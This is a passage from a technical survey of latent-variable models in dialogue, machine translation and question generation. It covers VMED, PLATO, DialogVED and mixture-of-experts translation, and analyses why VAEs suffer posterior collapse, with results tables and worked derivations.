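In Le and colleagues' model, VMED, the mixture prior comes from an external memory of 16 vectors. Before each word, the decoder makes $K$ reads from the memory. Half of each vector it reads gives the mean of a Gaussian and the other half determines its standard deviation, so $K$ reads define a mixture of $K$ Gaussians. Each Gaussian's weight is proportional to the highest attention weight on any memory slot in its read. If the highest attention weights in two reads are 0.6 and 0.2, their Gaussians get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

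Le and colleagues' approximation of the KL term follows from Jensen's inequality. For an approximate posterior $f$, a prior $g = \sum_i \pi_i g_i$ and any positive weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g) \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i \left[\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g_i) + \log \frac{\beta_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\beta_i$ is proportional to $\pi_i e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f \| g_i)}$. Its value is then $-\log \sum_i \pi_i e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f \| g_i)}$, the formula that VMED uses. This is at most $\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g_i) + \log(1/\pi_i)$ for every component $i$. With four equally weighted Gaussians, it therefore exceeds the posterior's divergence from the nearest Gaussian by at most $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

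Le and colleagues also derive a bound on the KL terms summed over a whole reply. Their proof of it assumes that wherever the posterior density is higher at one step than at another, the prior density is too, which training doesn't guarantee. Neither bound implies that the replies will vary.

The experiments used film dialogue (Cornell Movies and OpenSubtitles), questions and answers from health communities on LiveJournal, and Reddit comments about films. The deterministic baselines were a plain encoder-decoder, one with attention, and one with the same type of memory as VMED. The table gives BLEU-4 scores on the test data.

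| Dataset | Best deterministic model | CVAE | VMED, K = 1 | VMED, best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell Movies | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 (K = 4) |
| OpenSubtitles | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 12.9 (K = 3) |
| LiveJournal | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 9.8 (K = 3) |
| Reddit | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 (K = 3) |

These scores don't measure variety. For each input, Le and colleagues generated ten replies from every model with a latent variable, compared each with the single reference reply in the data, and averaged the scores. A system that gave ten different good replies, one identical to the reference and nine sharing no words with it, would average a BLEU of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that gave the same half-right reply ten times could score higher, at 0.2, even though its replies didn't vary at all.

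For the same reason, the CVAE's low scores don't prove that its replies were bad. Le and colleagues also looked at the replies and found them diverse but "often out of context", which is a more direct criticism. This criticism may not apply to Zhao and colleagues' version, because Le and colleagues left out the bag-of-words loss, an extra training term that encourages the model to use $z$.

Another weakness is that Le and colleagues report test results for four values of $K$, the number of Gaussians, and the best value changes from dataset to dataset. On OpenSubtitles, BLEU-4 is 6.2, 8.8, 12.9 and 9.3 for $K$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so picking the best result overstates the model's performance. This can't explain the whole gain, though, because VMED beat the best deterministic model on all four datasets with two, three or four Gaussians, and on three datasets with one.

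VMED's sample replies are poor. Le and colleagues picked the examples at random from the 50 test inputs with the highest average scores, so these examples should show the models at their best. For the Reddit question about the best scene in film history, VMED generated "The opening scene from history movie" and "The psycho scene in fight from". The CVAE generated "Inception god! Not by a shark", and two of the deterministic models generated "The scene in". VMED's replies stay on the subject of film scenes and differ from one another, but most are ungrammatical.

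VMED probably produced replies closer to the references than its competitors did, and its samples were visibly varied. But Le and colleagues did not measure variety, have people rate the replies, or sample tokens from a deterministic model. Their claim that deterministic models are inadequate for dialogue therefore goes well beyond what their experiments tested.

### What pretraining changed

Many of the faults in these replies came from small networks and limited data rather than from the latent variable. From 2019, researchers could start from a Transformer already trained on large amounts of text. In *PLATO*, Bao, He and colleagues (2019) took the pretrained model BERT and trained it further on 8.3 million Twitter and Reddit exchanges. Their $z$ has 20 possible values, each meant to represent a different intention behind a reply. PLATO generates one reply for each value and picks the one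 it scores as most coherent.

Bao and colleagues also trained a version without $z$. Three crowdworkers rated the replies to 100 contexts on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Dataset | Latent variable | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 | Coherence | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | No | 0.357 | 0.064 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| Persona-Chat | Yes | 0.315 | 0.121 | 1.51 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
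| Daily Dialog | No | 0.322 | 0.246 | 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| Daily Dialog | Yes | 0.311 | 0.291 | 1.57 | 1.23 | 1.48 |

On both datasets, the replies became more varied and informative, and their overall ratings rose. BLEU fell, as it tends to when a model moves away from the safest wording. Taken at face value, these results answer the question better than any results from 2016 to 2018.

The version with $z$ also chose the best of 20 candidates, and picking from 20 sampled replies might have helped the version without $z$ just as much. PLATO returns only one reply per context, and its distinct-2 score measures variety across replies to different contexts, so the table doesn't show how much the 20 candidates for one context differ.

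One result suggests that the candidate replies differ a lot. When Bao and colleagues used the reference answers to pick the best candidate on a third dataset, of questions about videos, BLEU-4 rose from 0.435 to 0.689. The candidates therefore often included a much better answer than the one PLATO chose. Picking the best of twenty replies sampled token by token would also have raised the score, but there is no figure for how much.

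When the same team tried to scale PLATO up, training became unstable. Bao, He and colleagues (2020), in *PLATO-2*, solved this by first training an ordinary model without $z$ and adding $z$ in a second stage. They had each version hold conversations with itself. Crowdworkers found the second-stage version more engaging in 16 of 50 comparisons and the first-stage version in 3, with 31 ties. Again, the improvement can't be attributed to $z$ alone, because the second stage also added a separate model for choosing among candidates.

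A year later, the team trained *PLATO-XL* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2021), a model with 11 billion parameters and no latent variable, using the ordinary maximum-likelihood objective. In English conversations with itself, the model scored 1.80 out of 2 for engagingness, against 1.54 for PLATO-2. PLATO-XL was about seven times as large, so this is not a fair test of $z$, but it does show that a strong chatbot could be built without a latent variable.

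Chen, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *DialogVED*, went back to a Gaussian $z$, this time in an encoder-decoder that they pretrained on 215 million Reddit exchanges. They compared several decoding methods:

| Latent variable | Decoding | Daily Dialog: BLEU-2 | Daily Dialog: distinct-2 | Persona-Chat: BLEU-2 | Persona-Chat: distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Beam search | 0.407 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.062 |
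| Yes | Beam search | 0.421 | 0.232 | 0.399 | 0.094 |
| Yes | Greedy | 0.410 | 0.265 | 0.387 | 0.103 |
| Yes | Top-k, k = 100 | 0.370 | 0.372 | 0.357 | 0.273 |

With beam search, adding $z$ raised both BLEU-2 and distinct-2 on both datasets, so quality as measured by BLEU-2 did not fall. But the gain in variety on Daily Dialog was small. Distinct-2 rose only from 0.222 to 0.232, while sampling tokens with $z$ raised it to 0.372. Sampling also lowered BLEU-2, although in dialogue a lower BLEU may only mean that the replies differ from the single reference. The table has no row for sampling without $z$. If that had also reached about 0.37, the latent variable would have added almost nothing to the variety of sampled replies.

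The version without $z$ scored highest on six of seven measures for the questions about videos, where accuracy matters more than variety. Its BLEU-4 score was 0.506, against 0.489 for the version with $z$ and beam search.

### Latent variables in dialogue since 2022

A chatbot that supports someone in distress can ask a question, offer reassurance or make a suggestion, and several of these may be reasonable replies to the same message. *PoKE* (Xu, Meng and Wang, 2022) used a CVAE to represent this choice of strategy, rather than variety in general.

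Latent variables have practical disadvantages in large language models. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) points out that adding one usually requires fine-tuning the whole model along with extra networks, which is expensive, and that the weights of many leading models are not public. It instead has the language model write several replies and then selects one according to preferences, which keeps PLATO's generate-and-select procedure but drops $z$. *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), which simulates parent-child conversations about sexual health, gets its variety from different scenarios, agent behaviours and prompts.

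Dialogue researchers still use latent variables. *Mixture of Decoders for Diverse Dialog Response Generation* (2026) describes a CVAE with a separate decoder for each value of a discrete $z$. The work is probably older than its date suggests, because the paper claims to be the first to apply mixture modelling to neural dialogue, although Le and colleagues had already used a mixture prior in 2018. *V-VAE* (2025), where $z$ is the speaker's persona, is a clearer recent example. An existing language model infers the persona from a reply, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the reply from the persona and the conversation. The method mainly aims to control how the chatbot talks, rather than to make its replies more varied.

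## Do latent variables help in translation and question answering?

A translator has to keep the meaning of the source, while someone replying to a remark can also choose what to say. If $M$ is the meaning of an output $Y$, the conditional entropy splits the same way:

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(M \mid X) + H(Y \mid M, X)$$

The first term is variety in meaning and the second is variety in wording. Both can be large in dialogue. In translation, the first should be close to zero unless the source is ambiguous, so good translations differ mainly in word choice and word order. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) describes the set of acceptable translations as small compared with the sets of acceptable outputs in other tasks.

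Some texts allow a wider range of faithful translations than others. In *PaliBench*, Metzger and Phophichit (2026) compare English translations of Buddhist scriptures. For a key term, one translator may use a Latinate philosophical word, another may use a colloquial English one, and a third may keep the Pali word and explain it. They consider all three equally faithful.

A latent variable $z$ should therefore help less in translation than in dialogue. Beam search already works well, even though exact search often returns an empty string. The decoder can get most of the information for the translation from the source sentence through attention, which makes $z$ easy to ignore. Extra variety is also riskier than in dialogue, because a translation that adds new content is usually wrong.

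### How well does a deterministic model match human translators?

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a standard model without $z$ learns the range of translations that people produce. One experiment replaced certain words in the training data with one of two substitutes at a fixed rate. Samples from the trained model contained the two substitutes in nearly the right proportions, so the model had learned the variation, but beam search produced the more common substitute too often.

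Another check used a short source sentence with 798 human translations, of which only 36 were distinct. The model's probabilities matched the human frequencies fairly well.

On ordinary sentences, the match was worse because the model's samples differed from each other more than human translations do. Pairs of human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU against each other of 44.5 in French and 32.1 in German, compared with 28.6 and 24.2 for pairs of model samples.

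Ott and colleagues also collected ten human translations for each of 500 English sentences and compared the model's French outputs with them. They matched each output to the most similar human translation, then counted how many of the ten had at least one match.

| | Beam of 5 | Beam of 200 | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations matched, out of 10 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Average BLEU against the closest human translation | 65.7 | 56.4 | 39.1 |

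Sampling covered more of the human translations, but the typical sample was much worse than the typical beam search output. The count also somewhat overstates sampling's coverage, because even a bad output counts as covering the human translation closest to it.

An experiment with faulty training data suggests why the samples are poor. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs had a "translation" that was largely a copy of the source sentence. When Ott and colleagues added exact copies, but no partial ones, to clean data at a low rate, the model's samples contained too few exact copies. Exact and partial copies together roughly matched the rate of copies in the training data. The model had moved some probability from outputs in its training data to similar outputs that were not there. It may also move probability from good translations to similar sentences, which are often slightly wrong.

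The copies hurt beam search in a different way. The first word of a copy is unlikely, but after about three copied words the model is almost certain to continue copying. A wide beam therefore keeps copies that a narrow beam usually drops at the first word. With copies in 1% of the training pairs, a beam of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points.

These results contradict the claim that a deterministic model can't represent variation in translation. The model's samples are already too varied, so a useful latent variable would have to improve them while keeping them different from one another.

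### Better scores from a variable that does little

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Neural Machine Translation*, added one Gaussian $z$ per sentence to a recurrent translation model. They hoped it would represent the overall meaning and compensate for mistakes in attention. Average BLEU rose from 30.72 to 32.07 for Chinese-English and from 16.40 to 17.13 for English-German. The longest Chinese sentences gained the most, 3.55 points.

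Quality therefore rose, but the experiment did not test variety. When translating, Zhang and colleagues set $z$ to the mean of its prior instead of sampling it, so each sentence had only one translation.

The gain may come from noise during training rather than from anything $z$ represents. The same network without the noise scored 30.44, slightly below the baseline. Such noise can reduce overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues describe their model as a regularized version of ordinary translation.

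Pagnoni, Liu and Li (2018), in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Neural Machine Translation*, provide some support for this explanation. They trained on 196,000 German-English sentence pairs and reported how far the approximate posterior moved from the prior:

| Model | KL per word | BLEU, beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | – | 30.22 |
| Latent variable, standard ELBO | 0.009 | 31.20 |
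| Latent variable, KL term multiplied by 0.25 | 0.454 | 30.96 |

For a 20-word sentence, the KL term is about a quarter of a bit in the second row and 13 bits in the third. The model with the highest BLEU therefore hardly used $z$, although its lead over the model that did use $z$ is small.

Schulz, Aziz and Cohn (2018), in *A Stochastic Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, thought a single $z$ per sentence was too coarse. They added a chain of Gaussian variables, one for the sentence and one for each word, each depending on the earlier ones. They argued that ordinary models assume one output per source sentence and so can't capture variation. In a footnote, they acknowledged that an ordinary model outputs a distribution, and that the decoding rule picks the single sentence.

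They translated TED talks from English and tried latent variables with 64, 128 or 256 dimensions. The table gives the range of BLEU scores across the three sizes.

| Model | Arabic | Czech | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 8.4 | 7.4 | 24.4 | 15.1 |
| One z per sentence | 8.4–8.9 | 7.3–7.4 | 24.0–24.8 | 15.3–15.7 |
| Chain of z | 8.2–8.8 | 7.5–7.7 | 23.2–25.3 | 15.4–15.9 |

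The chain improved Czech and German translation slightly at every size. For Arabic and French, it did better or worse than the baseline depending on the size, so the evidence that it improves quality is weak.

For these scores, Schulz and colleagues also fixed $z$ at its mean. To look at variety, they drew $z$ at random and took the most probable word at each position. The model with one $z$ per sentence then gave the same translation every time, while the chain gave different ones. They show only a few examples, and not all of them are good. For "They undertook a study", two draws gave German verbs meaning "designed" and "introduced". Schulz and colleagues did not compare these translations with ones sampled token by token from the baseline.

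### Experts that translate differently

Shen and colleagues' mixture of experts is a better test because they compared it with several ways of getting varied outputs from a model without $z$. Their main version assigns each example to one expert, with equal priors and a shared decoder. The table shows English-German results with ten outputs per sentence. Diverse beam search penalizes words that earlier groups of outputs have used, and top-2 sampling is top-k sampling with $k = 2$.

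| Method | BLEU | Pairwise BLEU | Human translations matched, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 37.8 | 24.1 | 4.6 |
| Top-2 sampling | 60.0 | 47.8 | 3.7 |
| Beam search | 69.9 | 73.0 | 3.1 |
| Diverse beam search | 60.0 | 53.7 | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 63.8 | 50.2 | 4.0 |
| Human translators | 69.6 | 35.5 | – |

The mixture produced more varied outputs than beam search, but their quality was lower. It beat diverse beam search on both variety and quality. Top-2 sampling was slightly more varied than the mixture but 3.8 BLEU points worse. With 20 outputs per sentence, the two were almost equally varied (47.1 for the mixture and 46.7 for top-2 sampling), and the mixture was still 1.9 BLEU points better.

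This is the best evidence from translation that a latent variable can improve on token sampling. It isn't conclusive, because Shen and colleagues did not try nucleus sampling or a lower temperature. The mixture's translations were still much more alike than human ones, especially for Chinese-English, where their pairwise BLEU was 51.6, compared with 25.3 for human translations.

The experts learned to differ in small but consistent ways. In translations from Chinese, which has no grammatical tense, one expert tended to use the past tense and another the present. They also differed in their use of "this" and "that", and of "per cent" and "%". This fits the expectation that $z$ in translation mostly represents wording, along with details the source leaves open.

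An earlier mixture model, which divides each example among the experts, did less well. *Sequence to Sequence Mixture Model for Diverse Machine Translation* reports significant gains in both BLEU and variety with four experts. But when Shen and colleagues tested the same kind of model, its translations were only slightly more varied than those from beam search in German (68.9 against 73.0, where lower means more varied) and less varied in French (80.4 against 77.1).

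### How an expert goes unused

Mixtures can fail because an expert that does better early on gets more training. Suppose two experts are nearly identical, but one gives each word of a 25-word translation a 10% higher probability. It then gives the whole sentence a probability $1.1^{25}$, or about 11, times as high. With equal priors, it gets 92% of the weight for that example, or all of it if training assigns each example to one expert. Learning from that example gives it a larger lead on the next one, while the other expert hardly trains.

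Shen and colleagues saw this when they gave each expert its own decoder and updated the assignments at every step. In one version, the three experts had BLEU scores of 26.1, 0.0 and 0.0. Pairwise BLEU was also 0.0, which would look like perfect variety without a check on quality. Sharing a decoder prevents this because training one expert also improves the others.

The experts can also become too similar. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can make the choice of expert almost random. With two experts and a dropout rate of only 10%, the preferred expert changed for 42% of examples at the start of training. Experts that train on random shares of the data learn the same thing. In the version with equal priors and one expert per example, turning off dropout only for the assignment step lowered pairwise BLEU from 87.6 to 53.1 and BLEU from 66.1 to 62.6.

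Shen and colleagues also tested a variational model like the one by Zhang and colleagues, drawing $z$ at random. The model ignored $z$ and gave nearly identical translations.

### Reading the style from the target sentence

Comparing every expert on every example makes a large mixture slow to train. *Target Conditioning for One-to-Many Generation* (Lachaux, Joulin and Lample, 2020) uses an extra encoder that reads the target sentence and assigns it to one of $K$ "domains". The decoder receives a vector for that domain in place of the usual start token. Training speed doesn't depend on $K$. To translate a new sentence, the model decodes once for each domain.

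| Model (BLEU / pairwise BLEU) | English-German | English-French | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 59.8 / 48.8 | 72.6 / 64.4 | 35.7 / 47.5 |
| Target domains | 55.4 / 46.2 | 65.9 / 57.3 | 34.7 / 52.5 |

For German and French, the new model's translations were more varied than the mixture's but lower in quality. For Chinese-English, they were worse on both measures. With this method, $z$ takes less computation to train, but the translations aren't clearly better.

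Domains can go unused as well. The encoder sometimes assigned every sentence to one domain, and the decoder produced invalid output when given any of the others. Lachaux and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that rewarded the encoder for using all the domains equally often. When the reward was too large, the encoder spread sentences evenly across domains regardless of their style, and the decoder learned to ignore the domain.

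They also tried an encoder that read the source sentence instead of the target. The translations became almost identical, with a pairwise BLEU of 97.2. The decoder already has the source, so a domain based on it adds nothing. To be useful, $z$ has to represent something about the target that the source doesn't determine.

### How varied are translations from large language models?

Recent systems mostly get alternative translations from the decoding rule. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) samples several candidates from ALMA-7B, a language model fine-tuned for translation, and chooses among them with an automatic quality score. It cites 2024 work for the claim that large language models usually produce more varied candidates than dedicated translation models. For one encoder-decoder system, it uses diverse beam search instead, because it was hard to get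 translations that were both varied and good by sampling.

Varied translations can also be useful as training data. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trains models on several machine translations of each sentence. Sampling, especially top-k, produced a richer vocabulary than beam search. A further experiment indicated that the benefit of using several translations came from their variety, not from one particularly good translation in each set.

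*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that, across 54 languages, machine translations were also more literal than human ones, but recent language models had narrowed the gap considerably. When the models repeatedly revised their own translations, the results became less literal each time. This is only indirect evidence about variety, since a system could give the same non-literal translation every time.

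Variety across many texts matters too. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that human language varies from speaker to speaker. Ten translators may produce ten styles even if each is consistent, whereas a single system used by everyone may produce one. *Lexical and Syntactic Diversity* (2026) calls reduced lexical diversity a well-documented feature of machine translation, and measures lexical diversity by how many different translations a system uses for the same word.

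A direct comparison with people needs several human translations of each sentence, and *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) notes that such reference sets are scarce. Metzger and Phophichit tested ten language models on PaliBench, which has three translations for each of 1,700 passages. But they scored how close the outputs were to the human translations, and a model could do well on this by always giving the same good translation.

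### When should answers vary?

In question answering, variety is useful when a question has several valid answers, as long as each answer given is valid. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses prompts that range from naming the days of the week, which has seven correct answers, to suggesting a title for a memoir, which has no fixed number.

Other questions are ambiguous. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the general release on 16 November. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the questions in a standard benchmark were ambiguous. Their task is to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one, so the ideal output is a single response that covers all the readings. A model that drew one reading at random through $z$ would sometimes give one date and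 sometimes the other, without telling the user why.

Many factual questions have one true answer, so only the wording should vary. Suppose a model answers a question about the date of a battle ten times, giving "1066" six times and "It was in 1066" four times. The entropy of the strings is 0.97 bits, but the entropy of the meanings is zero. If it instead gives 1066 five times, 1067 three times and 1166 twice, the entropy of the meanings is 1.49 bits, and at least half of its answers are wrong.

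This second quantity, called semantic entropy, is an estimate of $H(M \mid X)$. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a measure of a model's uncertainty. The method samples several outputs, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the group frequencies. A low value doesn't prove that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Gaps in what the model learned can produce a high value, but so can an ambiguous question or one with many valid answers.

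*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure, semantic entropy, to translation to test whether a model is sensitive to ambiguity in Chinese sentences. It assumes that an ambiguous sentence should lead to English translations with more varied meanings, so high entropy is a good sign when the sentence is ambiguous and a bad one when it is clear.

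### Latent variables for writing questions

Researchers have tested latent variables more directly on question generation, the task of writing a question about a given text. For "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", the question could be who won the prize, when she won it or what it was for. These questions differ in meaning, unlike good translations of the same sentence, but the text still limits them more than a remark in conversation limits the replies to it.

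Bahuleyan and colleagues compared two models with a latent variable on SQuAD, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. One model used ordinary attention, and in the other the attention output was also random. The model with random attention generated more varied questions at about the same BLEU. This supports their argument that ordinary attention lets the decoder bypass $z$. Since both models had a latent variable, the comparison doesn't show whether $z$ gives better variety than sampling tokens from a deterministic model.

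Jain, Zhang and Schwing (2017) used a variational autoencoder to generate different questions about a single image. An image often allows many questions, so a latent variable suits this task better than it suits translation.

The evidence on question answering is much thinner. Le and colleagues' gains on health questions show only that the generated answers were closer to a single reference answer, and on questions about videos, Chen and colleagues' model mostly did better without $z$. Schulz and colleagues also mention a 2016 model by Miao, Yu and Blunsom, which uses a latent variable to choose among existing sentences rather than write answers.

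None of these experiments tests whether drawing $z$ finds more correct answers than sampling tokens does. A useful test would use questions with known sets of valid answers, give both methods the same number of attempts, and count the distinct correct answers and the wrong ones.

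## Why do language models learn to ignore the latent variable?

Some translation models with a latent variable, such as Schulz and colleagues' model with one $z$ per sentence, produced the same output for every draw of $z$. Researchers call this failure posterior collapse, because the approximate posterior becomes equal to the prior for every training example. The value of $z$ then contains no information about the target output, and the decoder ignores it.

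Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, gave the first detailed account of collapse in text. In their autoencoder, one recurrent network read a sentence and produced a distribution over $z$, and another had to write the same sentence from a sample of $z$. They hoped $z$ would represent style, topic and broad syntax, but nearly every training run ended with a KL term of zero, and the model became an ordinary language model.

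They got the model to make some use of $z$ by phasing in the KL term and hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder during training. In a further test, they hid all of the earlier words. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of a test sentence, so lower is better.

| Decoder | Latent variable | Reconstruction | KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees earlier words | No | 100 | – | 100 |
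| Sees earlier words | Yes | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Sees no earlier words | No | 135 | – | 135 |
| Sees no earlier words | Yes | 110 | 15 | 125 |

When the decoder had the earlier words as input, $z$ lowered the reconstruction loss by 1 but added 2 in KL. Without those words, $z$ lowered the reconstruction loss by 25 and added 15 in KL. The totals with $z$ are upper bounds, so the true values may be slightly lower, but $z$ clearly helped the weaker decoder much more.

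### Why a strong decoder gains nothing

Training minimizes the negative ELBO, which is the reconstruction loss plus the KL term. In the earlier "Thank you" example, "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" are equally common translations. An autoregressive decoder that ignores $z$ gives each possible first word a probability of one half, so the first word adds a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The first word determines the second, so the second adds no loss.

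Now let $z$ be a fair coin under the prior. The recognition network always sets it to heads for "Danke schön" and tails for "Vielen Dank", and the decoder outputs the matching phrase. The reconstruction loss is now zero, but the KL divergence between a certain outcome and a fair coin is 0.693, so the total loss is still 0.693.

The result is worse if the two networks don't match. Suppose the recognition network sets the coin correctly only 90% of the time, while the decoder gives 99% probability to the phrase that corresponds to the coin. The KL term falls to 0.368. But one time in ten, the decoder receives the wrong side of the coin and gives the correct phrase a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 nats. The average reconstruction loss is 0.470, which brings the total to 0.838.

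| Decoder | Use of z | Reconstruction | KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | None | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Autoregressive | Perfect | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Autoregressive | 90% against 99% | 0.470 | 0.368 | 0.838 |
| Parallel | None | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Parallel | Perfect | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The last two rows are for a decoder that predicts the two words independently. Without $z$, its loss is 0.693 for each word, so the coin halves its total loss.

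Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) turned this into a general argument in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*. By the earlier derivation, the negative ELBO equals $-\log p(Y \mid X)$ plus the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors. If the decoder can match the data without $z$, using $z$ can't lower the average of the first term, and any mismatch between the posteriors increases the total. In the third row of the table, the true posterior is 99% and the approximate one is 90%. The divergence between them is 0.144, which accounts for the whole excess over 0.693. If the decoder also used 90%, the total would return to 0.693.

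In practice, a recognition network usually outputs a Gaussian, which rarely matches the true posterior exactly. A decoder that ignores $z$ avoids this mismatch, because the true posterior then equals the prior. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that a sufficiently strong decoder should ignore $z$ even if training finds the exact optimum. In their account, $z$ holds only the information that the decoder can't model by itself.

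The total loss is the same whether $z$ determines the topic of a reply or the first few words do. The training objective therefore doesn't reward choosing the topic before the first word, which is what $z$ was meant to do.

### When the recognition network lags behind

The argument assumes that the decoder can match the data without $z$, but real decoders can't do so perfectly. A model that uses $z$ may therefore fit the data better, but training can still fail to find it, as He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) showed in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*.

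They trained a model with a single number as $z$ on artificial ten-word sequences, which made the true posterior easy to compute. They then compared its mean with that of the approximate posterior for 500 sequences throughout training. Both means started near zero for every sequence. The true posterior means then began to spread out, which showed that the decoder was starting to use $z$, but the approximate means produced by the recognition network stayed near zero. The mismatch penalty pulled the true posterior back towards the approximate one, and the model collapsed.

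He and colleagues then changed only the order of the updates. Early in training, they updated the recognition network until it stopped improving, usually 30 to 100 times, before each update of the decoder. The model no longer collapsed. The same change worked on two sets of real text, questions and answers from Yahoo and reviews from Yelp, with the standard ELBO and the same networks:

| Model | Yahoo: cost | Yahoo: KL | Yelp: cost | Yelp: KL |
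|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
| Latent variable, usual training | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| Latent variable, extra recognition updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 |

This is strong evidence that lag can cause collapse, because nothing else changed. It also shows that the collapsed models were not the best available. But using $z$ gained only about 1 nat out of more than 300, and on Yahoo the model with $z$ was no better than an ordinary language model. Chen and colleagues' argument was therefore nearly right for these decoders.

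The recognition network may have other weaknesses besides lag. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) attributes collapse partly to encoders that produce very similar features for different texts. In its experiments, pooling the encoder's states over the whole text, instead of using only the last one, prevented collapse.

### Noise that drowns out the signal

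A more recent explanation concerns $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise in $z$. The KL term pushes $\sigma$ towards 1, its value under the usual prior, with a force of $1/\sigma - \sigma$. Reconstruction usually pulls $\sigma$ down, because a noisy $z$ is less useful to the decoder.

Demisse (2026) argues in *λ-VAE* that collapse follows if the pull from reconstruction fades faster than the push from the KL term. If the pull is $2(1-\sigma)^2$, then at $\sigma = 0.9$ it is 0.02, about a tenth of the push, which is 0.21. At $\sigma = 0.99$, the pull is a hundredth of the push, too weak to stop $\sigma$ from reaching 1.

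Noise also reduces how much the decoder loses in a collapse. If the values of $z$ match the prior overall, one dimension carries about $-\ln \sigma$ nats of information. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 0.693 nats, enough to record the coin flip in the translation example. At $\sigma = 0.9$ it is only 0.105 nats, so the decoder loses little when the remaining information disappears.

Demisse tested this on images and artificial data but not on text. The proof assumes the rate at which the reconstruction pull fades. Demisse expects it to fade especially fast in autoregressive decoders, and cites an experiment in which PixelCNN, a decoder that generates an image pixel by pixel, collapsed badly. This result fits the explanation but could equally be due to the decoder's strength.

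*Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives* (2020) also lists noisy gradients among the immediate causes of collapse, and points out that collapse reduces or removes the noise from sampling $z$. Bowman and colleagues had similarly suspected that random changes in $z$ disturbed the decoder early in training, so it learned to ignore $z$ and predict each word from the previous ones. After that, hardly any gradient reached the recognition network.

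### Collapse in models without a strong decoder

Posterior collapse also occurs in models far simpler than a language model. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied linear models, in which the data are a weighted sum of the latent variables plus Gaussian noise:

$$x = Wz + \mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

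Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, not in $z$. Suppose the data are two unrelated measurements with variances of 4 and 1, and the model has a single latent variable. If $\sigma^2$ is fixed at 5, the noise alone allows for more variation than either measurement has, so the best weights for $z$ are zero. If $\sigma^2$ is fixed at 2, the model fits the data better when it uses $z$ for the first measurement.

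If training also adjusts $\sigma^2$, a collapsed model settles at $\sigma^2 = 2.5$, the average of the two variances. This is less than the first measurement's variance of 4, so the likelihood still rises if $z$ starts to explain that measurement, and training can move out of the collapsed state.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a general threshold of this kind in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. Collapse begins when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most (4 in the example).

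Many researchers had blamed the KL term for collapse. Lucas and colleagues proved that in the linear case the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood, so exact maximum-likelihood training could get stuck at the same points. They then trained nonlinear networks with 200 latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images.

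| Starting σ² | Collapsed, σ² fixed | ELBO, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | ELBO, σ² learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −1,450 | 74% | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | −1,022 | 48% | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | −3,697 | 29% | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | −38,613 | 23% | −1,031 |

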